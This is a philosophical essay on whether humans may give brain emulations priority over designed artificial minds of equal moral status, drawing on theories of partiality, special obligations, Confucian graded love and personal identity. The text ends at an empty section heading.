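# Partiality and special obligations as a defence of favouring human-derived minds

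## Emulations, designed minds and the argument for priority

A human-derived mind is a mind that runs on a computer and was made by copying a human brain. Nobody has yet made one, and nobody knows whether any present AI system has a mind that matters morally. Philosophers have nonetheless begun to ask how humans should treat artificial minds of different origins if such minds come to exist. They ask, for example, whether humans could rightly put copies of people first while granting that other artificial minds have the same abilities and matter just as much. One possible defence is that this would be another case of the partiality people show in ordinary life. Parents feed their own children before other people's, and governments look after their own citizens first, yet few parents think that other people's children are worth less.

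### Two kinds of artificial mind

An *emulation* is a digital mind made by copying the structure and function of a particular human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs, by any method, while an emulation must also reproduce the brain's internal chain of causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can pick up the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. By this standard, a chatbot trained on a dead relative's letters is not an emulation of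 her.

A *designed mind* is an artificial mind that engineers build or train without copying any particular person's brain. The AI systems that companies now train would be designed minds if they ever came to have minds. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) discusses a similar pair, whole-brain emulations and the capable, agent-like successors of today's deep learning systems, but its main example doesn't fit neatly into either category. Emma is an imaginary emulation whose developers scan the brains of thousands of volunteers and set many of her parameters to averages across them. She is barely coherent at first and needs the equivalent of several million years of biological processing before her thinking becomes even partly functional. Emma is strictly a designed mind because she copies no particular person, yet she was made from human brain data. We can therefore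 use a separate word, *descent*, for an origin in a human being, by birth or by copying a human brain, apart from any present capacities or relationships. Emma's case suggests that descent can be a matter of degree.

A faithful copy may require more than a brain's wiring. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum asks whether reproducing the connectome, the map of all the connections between neurons, would reproduce a person's personality, intelligence and conscious experience, or whether neurochemical details matter too. He separately asks whether a copy with the same psychology would be the same person. He recommends a healthy scepticism about the prospects of emulation. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, are more confident. They tentatively propose that a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious and can count as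 the survival of the person whose brain it copies. Although the question of identity may matter a great deal to the original's relatives, the argument for priority can begin without settling it, because a mind can matter without being the same person as its original.

Human brain emulation is still remote. Complete wiring diagrams at the level of single synapses, the contacts between neurons, exist only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail by late 2025 was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, roughly 0.00007% of the whole, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its some 16,000 cells. Computing power is less of a constraint than data. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. But as Asimov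 Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* explains, the team extrapolated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, and the model covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed. Publicity has overstated the field's progress. In March 2026 viral posts described a demonstration by the start-up Eon Systems as the upload of a fruit fly, and Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* objected that there was no agreed standard for such a claim. *The digital sphinx*, a response to the demonstration from researchers at the University of Washington, connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly body and trained the network between the two until the fly walked, so lifelike movement is poor evidence that anyone has copied a brain. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimated that real emulations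 of the fruit fly and the zebrafish were three to eight years away, and a human emulation a few decades away. Stanford has since announced a plan to train a digital twin of the human brain on five years of new data, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports open questions about its feasibility and its use.

### Status, partiality and special obligation

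*Moral status*, or moral worth, is how much a being's interests count in themselves, whoever is deciding. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a highest degree, full moral status, which all who have it share equally. It brings a very strong presumption against killing or otherwise interfering with the being and, on some accounts, strong reasons to aid it and to treat it fairly. These reasons are impartial, meaning that they hold for every moral agent, so an intelligent Martian would have the same reason not to kill a human child as the child's neighbours have.

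The child's parents have that reason and one more, which comes from being her parents. *Partiality* is giving more weight to some beings' interests because of one's relation to them, and it is easiest to see how it differs from a judgement about status by writing both down. Let *s* be a being's moral status and *b* the size of the benefit that a chooser could give it. Let *w* be the *partiality weight*, the number by which a chooser multiplies the interests of a being she favours, where 1 is impartial. Then the importance of helping that being, for that chooser, is

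*w × s × b*.

*s* depends only on the being, while *w* also depends on who is choosing. Two children can have the same *s* even though each has a high *w* for her own mother and a *w* of 1 for other children's mothers. This is why the encyclopedia entry warns against inferring status from the strength of someone's reasons. It might be worse for a parent to kill his own child than a stranger's, even though the two children have equal status.

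The formula is a simplification that suits choices about whom to help, where benefits of different sizes compete, but suits prohibitions on harm rather badly. It is normally wrong to kill a being with full moral status even to save several others, and multiplying the others' interests by a large *w* does not obviously change that.

Some relations create duties as well as adding weight. A *special obligation* is a duty that someone owes to particular beings, rather than to everyone, because of a relation, role, promise or past act. *Special Obligations*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a poisoned drink to contrast it with a natural duty. Someone who knows that the person beside her at a bar is about to drink poison must warn him. She is the only one in a position to do so, but anyone else in her place would have the same duty. A promise to a friend, however,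 binds only the person who made it, even if a passer-by is better placed to do what was promised. Philosophers call reasons of this second kind *agent-relative*.

An *associative duty* is a special obligation that comes from being in a relationship or group, such as a family or a nation. A promise creates a special obligation, but not an associative one. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described associative duties as attaching, through social practice, to membership in a "biological or social group", with no need for choice or consent. The absence of choice matters for emulations because nobody chooses to share a human origin with them. Any duties humans have to emulations simply as fellow members of a group would have to be associative.

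A permission to favour someone differs from a duty to do so. Stroud's *Permissible Partiality* illustrates the difference with parents, who seem to be morally required, and not merely free, to favour their children in various ways. Someone who could save either her friend or a stranger may save the friend or toss a coin if she has only a permission, but tossing the coin wrongs the friend if she has a duty. In 1982 the philosopher Samuel Scheffler defended permissions of the weaker kind, as prerogatives that let an agent depart in some contexts from what impartial morality would demand. A defence of favouring emulations needs only a permission. A special obligation would establish more than that, provided that no stronger duty outweighed it.

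### Ada and Bel

Suppose the power fails in a building and the emergency supply can keep only one of two servers running. One runs Ada, an emulation of a dead schoolteacher. The other runs Bel, a designed mind with the same capacities to remember, plan, suffer and enjoy life. Neither has a backup, and each would lose a future of the same length and quality if shut down. These details rule out reasons for choosing between them that have nothing to do with partiality. Bostrom and Shulman point out, for instance, that a life-saving treatment might rightly go to a younger patient over an older one of equal status because the younger one gains more from it.

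The schoolteacher's death fits current methods, which require preserving, slicing and imaging the tissue after death to map a brain in enough detail. It also simplifies the case, because no living original competes with Ada for her family's loyalty.

The person at the switch could be Ada's daughter, a stranger or a public official. The daughter has a tie to Ada in particular, or at least to the woman whose brain Ada copies. The stranger is a human who has never met either mind and whose only special connection to Ada is a shared human origin. The official has no personal tie to either mind and acts for the public.

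Because *s* and *b* are the same for both minds, any partiality weight above 1 is enough to favour saving Ada. Her daughter will keep Ada's server on whether she counts her mother's interests at 1.01 times Bel's or at 100 times. The case therefore tests whether any partiality is legitimate, but it is little help in judging how much, which requires varying the number of minds at stake. If Bel's server also ran a second designed mind with as much to lose, and if benefits simply add up, the daughter would need a weight above 2 to choose Ada. With ten such minds on that server, she would need a weight above 10. Someone who thinks it plainly right to save Ada in the original power failure may hesitate well before the number of minds reaches ten.

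The choice is also a rescue, because the power failure threatens both minds and the daughter can save only one. If Bel's server were running safely on its own supply and she cut that supply to keep Ada running, she would be killing Bel, and the strong presumption that protects every being of full status would count against it. A defence of priority in rescue does not automatically extend to taking from designed minds what they already have.

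### The four premises

*Priority* means treating emulations' claims ahead of designed minds' equal claims, in rescue, resources or legal protection. The defence of priority runs as follows.

1. Ada and Bel have equal moral status.
2. Equal moral status allows priority for those to whom one is specially related.
3. Humans are specially related in this way to emulations and not to designed minds.
4. The relation is strong enough, and the chooser free enough, to justify the priority in question.

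Therefore humans may put emulations first.

Premise 1 rests on a principle that Bostrom and Shulman call Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, which holds that if two beings function alike and have identical conscious experience, a difference in origin alone cannot give one a higher moral status than the other. Strictly, the principle applies to Bel only if her functioning and conscious experience are identical to Ada's, and they need not be. Two human strangers have different memories and tastes but equal moral status. Extending the principle to a Bel who differs from Ada in such ways requires the further assumption that status depends on general capacities, such as the capacity to suffer or to plan a life, and not on the particular experiences a mind has had. Some theories let relationships or origins affect status. Mary Ann Warren held that a being with lesser capacities, such as a pet or a human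 baby, can gain status through its relationships with beings of higher status. Shelly Kagan gives severely cognitively disabled humans a higher status than animals with similar faculties, because the process that produced them could easily have produced someone with typical ones. Both proposals raise the status of beings whose own capacities would give them a lower one, so neither gives much support to ranking Ada above a Bel who has the same capacities.

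Premise 2 has the widest support in ordinary moral thinking, and the standard example is the parent who has two reasons to protect her own child. On its own, the premise shows only that equal status is compatible with unequal treatment. It does not show which relations justify partiality. Philosophers disagree about whether the justification comes from the relationship itself, the nature of the people in it or the commitments of the person who favours, and some reject the premise altogether.

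Most of the difficulty lies in premise 3, which makes two claims. One is that humans have the right sort of relation to emulations. The daughter plausibly has it to Ada, if a copied mother is close enough to a mother, but it does not follow that she has it to the emulation of somebody else's uncle. The general conclusion requires every human to be specially related to every emulation, and this does not follow even if every emulation has some human who is specially related to it. Only a tie that all humans share with all emulations could support the conclusion, and the obvious candidates are membership in a common group and descent. Relying on such a tie leaves the defence most exposed to the charge that it repeats past exclusions, since people have often used ancestry to give some people's claims lower priority.

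Premise 3 also claims that humans lack such a relation to designed minds, but this does not follow from the definition of a designed mind. If the stranger had promised Bel to keep the server running, she would have a special obligation to Bel and none to Ada. Bel might also have worked beside the daughter for twenty years. Special obligations can come from roles, promises and past acts as well as from origins, so humans can have many such obligations to minds that originate outside humanity.

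The two halves of premise 4 can fail separately. A relation may be real but too weak to justify what the chooser wants to do. Sharing a human origin might break a tie between Ada and Bel without justifying a law that puts emulations ahead of designed minds whenever electricity is short. A chooser may also have a strong relation but not be free to act on it, as would be true of the official if Ada were his mother. According to *Impartiality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being impartial takes different forms in different practices: between job candidates it presumably means choosing on merit, while between one's own children it means giving equal protection and care regardless of merit. An official who controls the emergency electricity supply must follow the rules of his own practice, and unless those rules give weight to human origin, he cannot give it weight there because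 he does so in his private life.

The conclusion therefore holds only when all four premises are true of the particular chooser and emulation. The daughter is the most likely to meet that condition. A policy of putting emulations first would require the premises to be true of strangers and officials too.

People may also favour emulations on two grounds that are easy to confuse with partiality. The first is that emulations matter more in themselves. This contradicts premise 1 and, if true, would give every chooser, including the intelligent Martian, a reason to save Ada, whereas partiality gives a reason only to those who stand in the right relation to her. The second is that a human origin is better evidence of sentience, the capacity to feel. Bradley and Saad suggest in Emma's case that likeness to a human brain is some sign of consciousness, but such evidence gives no reason to favour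 Ada once the chooser grants that Bel is her equal.

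## How special obligations fit with equal moral worth

Premise 2 of the defence holds that equal moral status allows priority for those to whom one is specially related. One challenge to it is the dilemma that anyone justifying a particular loyalty must either show that looking after one's own is an effective way to benefit humanity at large, or assume that one's own people are worth more than others. Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, explain that Scheffler, who names the dilemma after the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, rejects both options. He thinks people have responsibilities to their associates that do not derive from any general duty, and that they can accept these while believing that everyone has equal worth. If he is right, Ada's daughter can save her mother without first working out what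 would be best for the world, and without judging that Bel is worth less than Ada.

### Status, consideration and treatment

A being's moral status does not fully determine what a particular person owes it. Status is separate from *consideration*, which is how that person should take the being's interests into account, and from *treatment*, which is what she should then do. The philosopher Clare Palmer compares a pet dog with a wild coyote. The two have similar mental capacities, so a theory that bases status on capacities gives them equal status. Yet the dog's owner must feed it and take it to the vet, while she owes the coyote little more than to avoid harming it needlessly. The difference comes from the dog's dependence on her and the life they have shared.

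Consideration also varies in kind. Respect for autonomy is appropriate towards an adult but not an infant, and loyalty is appropriate between friends but not strangers. It would make little sense to ask whether loyalty reflects a higher status than respect. Ada's daughter may owe her mother visits, gratitude and patience. She owes Bel none of these, but nobody would conclude that Bel's interests count for less.

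The power failure is harder because both minds need the same thing, so one of them must come first. Putting Ada first may be consistent with their equal worth and still be unjustified. A judge who favours his golfing partner in a ruling, for example, could sincerely believe that the other party has equal worth.

One practical way to tell partiality from a hidden belief in superior worth is to look at what a person expects of others. A mother who saves her own child first, but thinks the neighbour's child equally valuable, should expect the neighbour to save their own child first. If she thinks the neighbour is making a mistake because her child matters more, she is ranking the children. Scheffler (2004), in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, holds that reasons arising from relationships are a legitimate form of partiality and do not conflict with the universality of ethics. The principle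 that parents may put their own children first is universal because it applies to every parent.

### Which ties count

People have claimed special ties to many kinds of others. In *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, Scheffler (1994) lists relatives, friends, neighbours, colleagues, fellow believers, classmates and even fellow gang members, and finds no obvious feature that all these relations share. Some are voluntary and some are not, and some are between people who have never met. His best explanation is that people see duties in almost any group or relationship that matters to them, and doubt the duties that others claim in groups they disapprove of. This explains why people hold these beliefs but doesn't show which of them are correct. Whether someone feels close to emulations or to a designed mind she works with, the tie will seem obvious to her. Premise 2 therefore needs an account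 of what makes a tie create a duty.

*Reductionists* hold that a special obligation is just a general duty applied to particular circumstances. On this view, everyone should keep promises, return benefits, honour trust and protect those who are vulnerable to their actions, and these duties arise most often in relationships. Consequentialists, who judge actions by the good they produce, have their own version. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that natural affection leads people to do good to those around them, and that disappointing the expectations it creates causes pain. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such reasons depend on the circumstances. If someone can give *x* units of good to a friend or *x* + 1 to a stranger, and the choice has no further effects, a consequentialist must favour the stranger.

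Reductionism makes partiality easy to reconcile with equal worth, but it provides very little reason to favour emulations as a class. Ada's daughter may have strong reasons to save her mother, who raised her and may now rely on her to pay for the server. A human stranger has no such reasons, because nobody makes a promise or incurs a debt merely by sharing an origin.

Most philosophers who write on the subject now reject reductionism and think that friendship itself creates obligations. Their main argument is that this fits how people understand their own actions. A woman who collects her mother from the airport will say she is doing it for her mother, not to fulfil a general duty to the vulnerable. Such explanations are some evidence about people's reasons, though people could be mistaken about what ultimately justifies their actions.

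Keller's *Partiality* (2013) considers three views of where reasons for partiality come from. Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* illustrates them with two burning houses. Your parents are in one, two strangers are in the other, and you have time to reach only one house. If the reason to choose your parents lies in your own projects, what matters is that they are *your* parents. If it lies in the relationship, what matters is that they are your *parents*. If it lies in the individuals, what matters is that they are Mike and Jean.

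The *projects view* draws on Bernard Williams, who imagined a man able to save only one of two drowning people, one of them his wife. Williams thought that a husband who stopped to ask whether morality permitted him to choose her would have one thought too many. On this view, a relationship gives someone reasons because it is one of the projects she has built her life around. The usual objection is that this bases the rescue on the rescuer's own projects rather than on the person in danger. The view also doesn't tie permission to favour a mind to that mind's human origin. An engineer who has devoted thirty years to Bel would have a reason to save Bel, while a human with no interest in emulations would have no special reason to save Ada.

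Scheffler defends a version of the *relationships view* in his 1997 paper "Relationships and Responsibilities". He starts from the claim that people have good reason to value some of their relationships for their own sake. Valuing a relationship in this way partly consists in seeing it as a source of special reasons to act for the other person, so people have good reason to see themselves as having special responsibilities. Someone who claimed to treasure a friendship, but saw no more reason to visit that friend in hospital than to visit anybody else, would not value the friendship in Scheffler's sense. Thinking a relationship valuable does not by itself create a special responsibility. A wife may believe she must honour her marriage to an abusive husband, but if she has no good reason to value the marriage, she has no such responsibility.

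In *Which Relationships Justify Partiality?*, Kolodny (2010) addresses the title question with a theory of resonance, which starts from single encounters. One act of kindness calls for gratitude, and a long history of kindness from the same person calls for a similar but deeper response. Lovett and Riedener (2025), in *Touching the Good*, explain special relationships as contact with value. They start with a neighbour, Lynn, who must run a household and a business alone after her partner's car accident. Thousands of people are in Lynn's position, but you live next to Lynn. Both accounts seem to require that something has happened between the two parties, and a human who has never met Ada has had no history or contact with her.

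One objection to the relationships view is that it misidentifies the reason for partiality. If your friend is drowning, your reason to save her surely isn't that her death would end the friendship. On Keller's preferred *individuals view*, the reason lies in the friend herself. This raises a problem for Ada's daughter, because premise 1 grants that Bel has the same worth as Ada. Keller answers that a relationship lets us see a person's value more clearly, and that the partiality of someone close is itself good for that person. Being put first by her daughter may well be good for Ada in this way, but it is harder to see why being put first by a human stranger would be.

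Several philosophers combine special obligations with equal moral worth by treating relationships as intensifiers. Ada's need gives everyone a reason to help her, and the relationship makes that reason stronger for her daughter. In the formula *w × s × b*, *s × b* is the reason everyone shares and *w* is the effect of the relationship. This view preserves equal worth, but its defenders still have to explain why relationships strengthen reasons. It also has trouble explaining loyalty, because there seems to be no general reason to be loyal to everyone, so *w* has nothing to multiply.

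A shared origin is not sufficient by itself on any of these accounts. They explain why a daughter may favour her mother, and premise 2 is most secure in that case.

### Graded love

The Confucian tradition takes a broader view, in which concern for others should be strongest for parents and close family and weaken with distance, through neighbours and fellow citizens to foreigners. Artificial minds might be more distant still, in which case someone who showed them as much concern as human beings would be disloyal to her own kind. In the formula, *w* would fall gradually with distance, without a sharp line between insiders and outsiders.

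Whether this helps emulations depends on what counts as distance. If human origin were all that mattered, Ada would be closer than Bel to every human. But the Confucian ordering starts from family life, where people share a home and depend on one another. By that measure, a designed mind who has worked beside someone for twenty years could be closer to her than the emulation of a stranger from another continent. Human origin might be one part of closeness, which would support some partiality towards emulations but not a rule that puts all of them first.

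The oldest objection to graded love comes from the Mohists, followers of the fifth-century BC Chinese thinker Mozi. They argued for inclusive care, which extends to other people's families and states as well as one's own, and blamed partiality for much of the world's harm. They said a ruler who cares only about his own state will attack his neighbours, and a thief robs other households to enrich his own. Mozi also imagined a man who must entrust his family to a friend before a dangerous journey. He thought even a critic of inclusive care would choose a friend who practised it over one who looked after only his own family.

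The traveller's choice shows why people who depend on others may want those others to be impartial. Bel, whose survival depends on someone else's switch, is in the same position as the traveller's family. But the choice does not show that the traveller himself ought to be impartial, since he makes it out of special concern for his own family. A Confucian can answer the examples of invasion and theft more simply, by condemning both while still holding that people should help their parents first. Love can weaken with distance without disappearing. Mencius, who defended graded love in the fourth century BC, also held that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, whoever the child's parents were.

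### The voluntarist objection

Scheffler's 1994 lecture sets out two objections to associative duties. One, the *voluntarist objection*, is made on behalf of the person who would have the duty. It holds that people have special responsibilities only if they have done something to acquire them, such as accepting them explicitly, joining the group or taking its benefits. No one chooses to be human, so a stranger could reasonably ask why Ada's origin should give them any special responsibility to her.

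A consistent voluntarist has to give up a great deal of ordinary morality. Children do not choose their parents or siblings, and cannot resign from the relationship. Some voluntarists have appealed to tacit consent, which people give without saying so. John Locke argued that anyone who enjoys possessions under a government tacitly agrees to obey its laws. The political philosopher A. John Simmons replied that silence counts as consent only if the person knows that her consent is in question and can refuse without intolerable consequences. Nobody can opt out of human descent, so tacit consent would not help the stranger's case.

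Scheffler answers the voluntarist with the argument from valuing relationships. If people have good reason to value a relationship, they have reason to accept its responsibilities, even if they never chose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this with an imaginary West Side Reading Group, whose organisers count everyone in one part of town as a member. Members are supposed to attend meetings and recommend books. The group does some good, and a well-read resident might have reason to value belonging to it, yet she seems to do no wrong by staying at home.

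Scheffler could answer that an entry on a membership list is not a relationship in his sense. This seems fair, but it makes his account harder to apply to a tie based only on human origin, which people acquire much as the residents acquire their membership. Dworkin's conditions for a true community would also rule out a mere list. Members of a true community must regard their responsibilities as special to the group and owed by each member to every other, and must suppose that the group's practices show equal concern for all members. Humans and emulations might one day build such a community, but they would do so through their attitudes and practices, and Dworkin's conditions would not prevent them from including designed minds.

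The voluntarist objection matters less if the defence is only that people may favour human-derived minds, not that they must. The stranger bears no burden if she is merely allowed to save Ada first. She does bear one if a government adopts this favouritism as policy and taxes her to keep emulations running.

### The distributive objection

The *distributive objection* concerns people outside a special relationship. Scheffler imagines three people, A, B and C, who have no special ties and so give one another equal weight. A and B then join The In Group, and each now owes the other priority. If this priority is equivalent to a weight of 3, then when B and C both need A's help, B's claim counts three times as much as C's, although C's need has not changed. C still gives A and B the same weight. A and B already enjoy the rewards of membership, and they now also have stronger claims to each other's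 help.

Making membership voluntary does not solve the problem, because C has not agreed to anything. C could form a second group with other outsiders, but that would not be enough. If A and B are richer, their duty to put each other first will tend to keep wealth within their group. Designed minds could easily be in C's position. Some emulations would have living relatives with money and legal influence, while a newly trained mind might have nobody. Giving emulations priority would then add to an advantage they already had.

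One reply is that morality must permit people to commit themselves to putting each other first, because rewarding relationships require such commitments and are among the greatest goods in human life. Scheffler finds this reply insufficient. The effects on outsiders still limit which commitments people may make, and the reply explains why people may favour their associates but not why they must. A permission would be enough to defend giving human-derived minds priority, but this reply permits priority only in relationships that depend on it. A daughter who tossed a coin between her mother and a stranger might damage her relationship with her mother, whereas a human who tossed a coin between two minds she had never met would have no relationship with either to damage.

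Another reply draws on W. D. Ross, who held that people have special obligations in addition to a general duty of benevolence. Ties of family and friendship might then increase what people owe to their associates without reducing what they owe to everyone else. Members of a group also bear the burden of helping one another, which may offset some of their advantage. This is a good answer when there are enough resources for everyone. But if Ada and Bel run on separate servers and there is power for only one, anything that strengthens Ada's claim makes Bel less likely to survive.

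In his later work Scheffler accepts that the objection has force. Abizadeh and Gilabert report his view that valuable relationships provide "presumptively decisive reasons", which other moral considerations can outweigh. He sees a genuine tension between loyalty and equality and looks for a reasonable accommodation. Abizadeh and Gilabert think he misplaces the tension. In their view, friendship is valuable for its own sake, but its value depends on its being part of human well-being, and it creates special responsibilities only if it does not violate moral constraints that come from the equal worth of persons. They hold that loyalty can still conflict with particular duties, such as the duty to help someone in greater need, but not with equality itself.

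The two positions will often lead to the same decisions. They differ most clearly over relationships that depend on mistreating outsiders. If loyalty and equality are simply weighed against each other, such a relationship might create real obligations that justice then outweighs. On Abizadeh and Gilabert's account, it would create no obligations.

The distributive objection is strongest when the outsider is needier. In the power failure, Ada and Bel have equal needs and one must die, so a daughter's preference for her mother is about as defensible as partiality gets. A standing rule favouring emulations would be harder to defend, because designed minds would lose out in every such case.

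### Helping and harming

Partiality mainly affects whom people help, and has much less influence on whom they may harm. Scheffler describes several ways duties to associates can be stronger than duties to strangers. Someone should sacrifice more to help her brother than to help a stranger. If both need help and she can assist only one, she may be obliged to help her brother, sometimes even when the stranger's need is more urgent.

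He also mentions a more controversial view. Some people think a parent could harm a stranger, or violate the stranger's property rights, to provide a badly needed benefit for their own child, even where doing the same for another stranger would be wrong. On this view, partiality could weaken prohibitions on harm, but probably not by enough to matter for the gravest ones. Suppose, for illustration, that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 100 others, and that a partiality weight of 3 applies in full, so that each favoured person saved counts as three. Killing one stranger would then require saving at least 34 favoured people, since 33 would count as only 99. A parent trying to save one child would reach only 3 of the required 100.

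Without such a threshold, the formula would allow a parent to kill a stranger to obtain an organ for her child, because her child has a weight of 3 and the stranger has a weight of 1. Almost nobody believes this is permissible, even among those who think she should save her own child first from a fire. Likewise, Ada's daughter may put her mother first in the power failure, but she may not torture Bel for a password that would unlock more power, or force Bel to work to pay for Ada's server. The political philosopher David Miller adds that attachments which inherently involve injustice cannot ground special obligations.

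A relationship with someone can also make it worse to harm them than to harm a stranger. In Scheffler's example, a driver must steer a runaway trolley onto one of two tracks, where either her brother or a stranger is trapped. Many would say that she ought to steer towards the stranger. This choice involves harm, but it resembles a rescue because one person will be hit whatever she does.

Some forms of partiality may not apply even to choices of this kind. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* contrasts ties such as family and friendship, which generally justify partiality in any context, with nationality, which does so only in some. Preferring a compatriot does not seem right in many forced choices, including trolley problems. The choice between Ada and Bel is also forced, so if a shared human origin is more like nationality than like family, it might justify some kinds of preference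 but give a stranger no reason to save Ada first.

### The arithmetic of rescue

Where partiality does apply, the partiality weight limits how much the chooser may favour a mind. Suppose the weight is 3 and, as before, every mind has the same amount to lose and losses add up. The chooser may save one favoured mind over two others, because 3 is greater than 2, but not over four. If there are three others, the two sides are equal and she may choose either.

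The harm done by partiality also depends on how many minds are on each side. When a chooser can save only one of two minds, one dies in either case, and partiality affects only which one. When she saves one favoured mind instead of two others, one more mind dies than if she had been impartial. If she gave the favoured mind 10 times the weight of any other, she could save it instead of nine others, at a net loss of eight lives.

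The same weight applies to uncertain rescues. Suppose the emergency supply would give Ada's server a 40 per cent chance of surviving but would certainly save Bel's. With a weight of 3, Ada's chance counts as 1.2 against Bel's 1, so her daughter may still choose her. If Ada's chance were 30 per cent, it would count as 0.9, and the weight would no longer justify choosing her.

None of the accounts of partiality specifies what the weight should be. Ross gave no rule for weighing special obligations against general ones, and there may be no such rule. Assigning weights can still help people compare their own attitudes. Suppose someone would save her mother before five strangers, and would save an unknown emulation before one designed mind but not before two. She gives her mother a weight above 5 and a shared human origin a weight between 1 and 2. She therefore can't justify a large general priority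 for emulations by appealing to the strength of her feelings about her mother.

### The same permission for designed minds

If relationships allow humans to favour emulations, they also allow designed minds to favour one another. None of the main accounts of partiality requires a biological body or a human ancestor. Two designed minds who had worked together for years could have good reason to value their relationship, and each could be central to the other's projects. If a companion of Bel's controlled the switch, she could save Bel before Ada for the same sort of reason that Ada's daughter has for saving Ada first. Neither would be mistaken about Ada's or Bel's worth.

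AI systems could appeal to shared origin too. Two copies of the same trained system have a closer common origin than two unrelated humans. If common origin justifies partiality, such copies therefore have at least as strong a case for favouring each other as humans have for favouring emulations.

Equal permissions can still produce very unequal results. Imagine 100 power failures, each threatening one emulation and one designed mind, only one of which can be saved. If humans control 90 of the switches, designed minds control ten, and everyone favours their own side, 90 emulations and ten designed minds survive. Tossing a coin each time would also save 100 minds, but on average 50 of each kind. Scheffler's point about rich and poor groups applies here, because permission to favour one's own most benefits those who control the resources. If designed minds came to control 90 of the switches,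 the numbers would reverse. Humans who had defended the permission could then object to the unequal outcome, as designed minds could before. But they could not infer from it that designed minds thought emulations were worth less.

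## Kinship with an emulated person

Ada's daughter has the strongest claim to put an emulation first, provided that Ada is close enough to being her mother. Whether Ada is her mother depends on whether the schoolteacher who raised the daughter survives as Ada. Even if Ada is a new person, she might count as family, depending on what makes relatives special to each other.

### Whether Ada is the schoolteacher

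An emulation could be conscious and still be a different person from the original. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, asks readers to imagine a molecule-for-molecule twin. The twin would have the same kinds of experience as you, yet if someone killed you and spared the twin, you would be dead. In Chalmers's terms, the pessimistic view is that copying a brain and destroying the original leaves only a digital twin, while the optimistic view is that the original person survives as the emulation.

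Philosophers' views on this depend largely on their theory of personal identity. Biological theorists think a person survives only if her brain or body does, so they would say the schoolteacher is dead. Psychological theorists look for the right kind of continuity in memory and other mental states, which a good emulation might provide. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, philosophers considered a teletransporter that destroys someone's body and rebuilds it from new matter. Of those who favoured a psychological theory, 67 per cent thought the person would survive, compared with 12 per cent of those who favoured a biological one. Closest-continuer theorists hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, within certain limits. They could accept Ada as the schoolteacher because no living body competes with her.

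Chalmers gives an argument for each view. To support the pessimist, he imagines a scan that leaves the brain unharmed, so that a biological Dave and a digital Dave both exist the next day. It is natural to think the biological one is Dave and keeps his friends and possessions. If the digital one is not Dave, it is hard to see how destroying the biological one would make him Dave. To support the optimist, Chalmers imagines replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After 100 months Dave is entirely digital, and there is no month in which he plausibly died. If he can survive this, he can presumably survive the same process over a few hours, then over a few seconds, and then all at once.

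Chalmers leans towards optimism, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to copy it. The optimist's argument is also less secure for Ada than for Dave, because there was no half-digital stage between Ada's living brain and the emulation on the server. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that a person needs such intermediate stages to get from the brain to the server.

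A third position draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit. If surgeons could divide a brain and put each half into a new body, the two resulting people could not both be identical to the original person, because they are not identical to each other. Parfit thought each of them would still have the relation to the original person that matters in survival. Ada could likewise continue the schoolteacher's mental life in every way that matters without being the same person.

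### What the daughter would owe

If Ada is the schoolteacher, she is like a mother who has woken from a long coma. Her daughter owes Ada gratitude for her childhood and must keep any promises she made to Ada. The daughter can also ask Ada to forgive her or to release her from a promise, which nobody can ask of the dead.

If Ada continues the schoolteacher's mental life without being identical to her, the duties that concern love and company are fairly secure, because Ada remembers the daughter's first day at school, worries about her and can resume their conversations. Duties to a particular past person are less secure. If the schoolteacher once lent her daughter money, then strictly speaking the lender no longer exists. Ada might be treated as her heir and inherit the right to repayment, though a claim to gratitude is harder to inherit. A follower of Parfit would probably reply that the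 lack of identity is unimportant, because the schoolteacher already had in Ada everything worth wanting from survival.

If Ada is a new person with inherited memories, she never raised anybody, although she seems to remember doing it. The daughter owes her dead mother what people owe the dead, such as respect for their last wishes, but she owes Ada no thanks for her own upbringing. She may still have duties to Ada, because her mother may have asked her to look after the emulation, and because Ada will love her and be hurt by her coldness in a way no other mind would.

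Nina Brewer-Davis's account in *Partiality and the Significance of Shared History* might explain why these feelings matter. She thinks relationships give people reasons because the people in them shape one another's beliefs, desires and values. We owe acknowledgement to those who have shaped us and have a special responsibility for those we have shaped. The daughter shaped her mother over many years, and Ada's mind now carries the effects. The daughter could then be specially responsible for Ada, even though she owes the acknowledgement to her dead mother. But Brewer-Davis only briefly discusses influence that passes through other people, and she describes this extension of her account as speculative.

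In the power failure, the daughter's case for saving Ada is strong if Ada is her mother and nearly as strong if Ada has what matters in survival. If Ada is a new person, the case depends on when the power fails. On the day Ada first starts up, the daughter's reasons rest mostly on her mother's wishes and Ada's attachment to her. After ten years of talking every evening, the two have a relationship of their own, and whether Ada is the person who raised her no longer matters much.

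### Genes, care and the unknown parent

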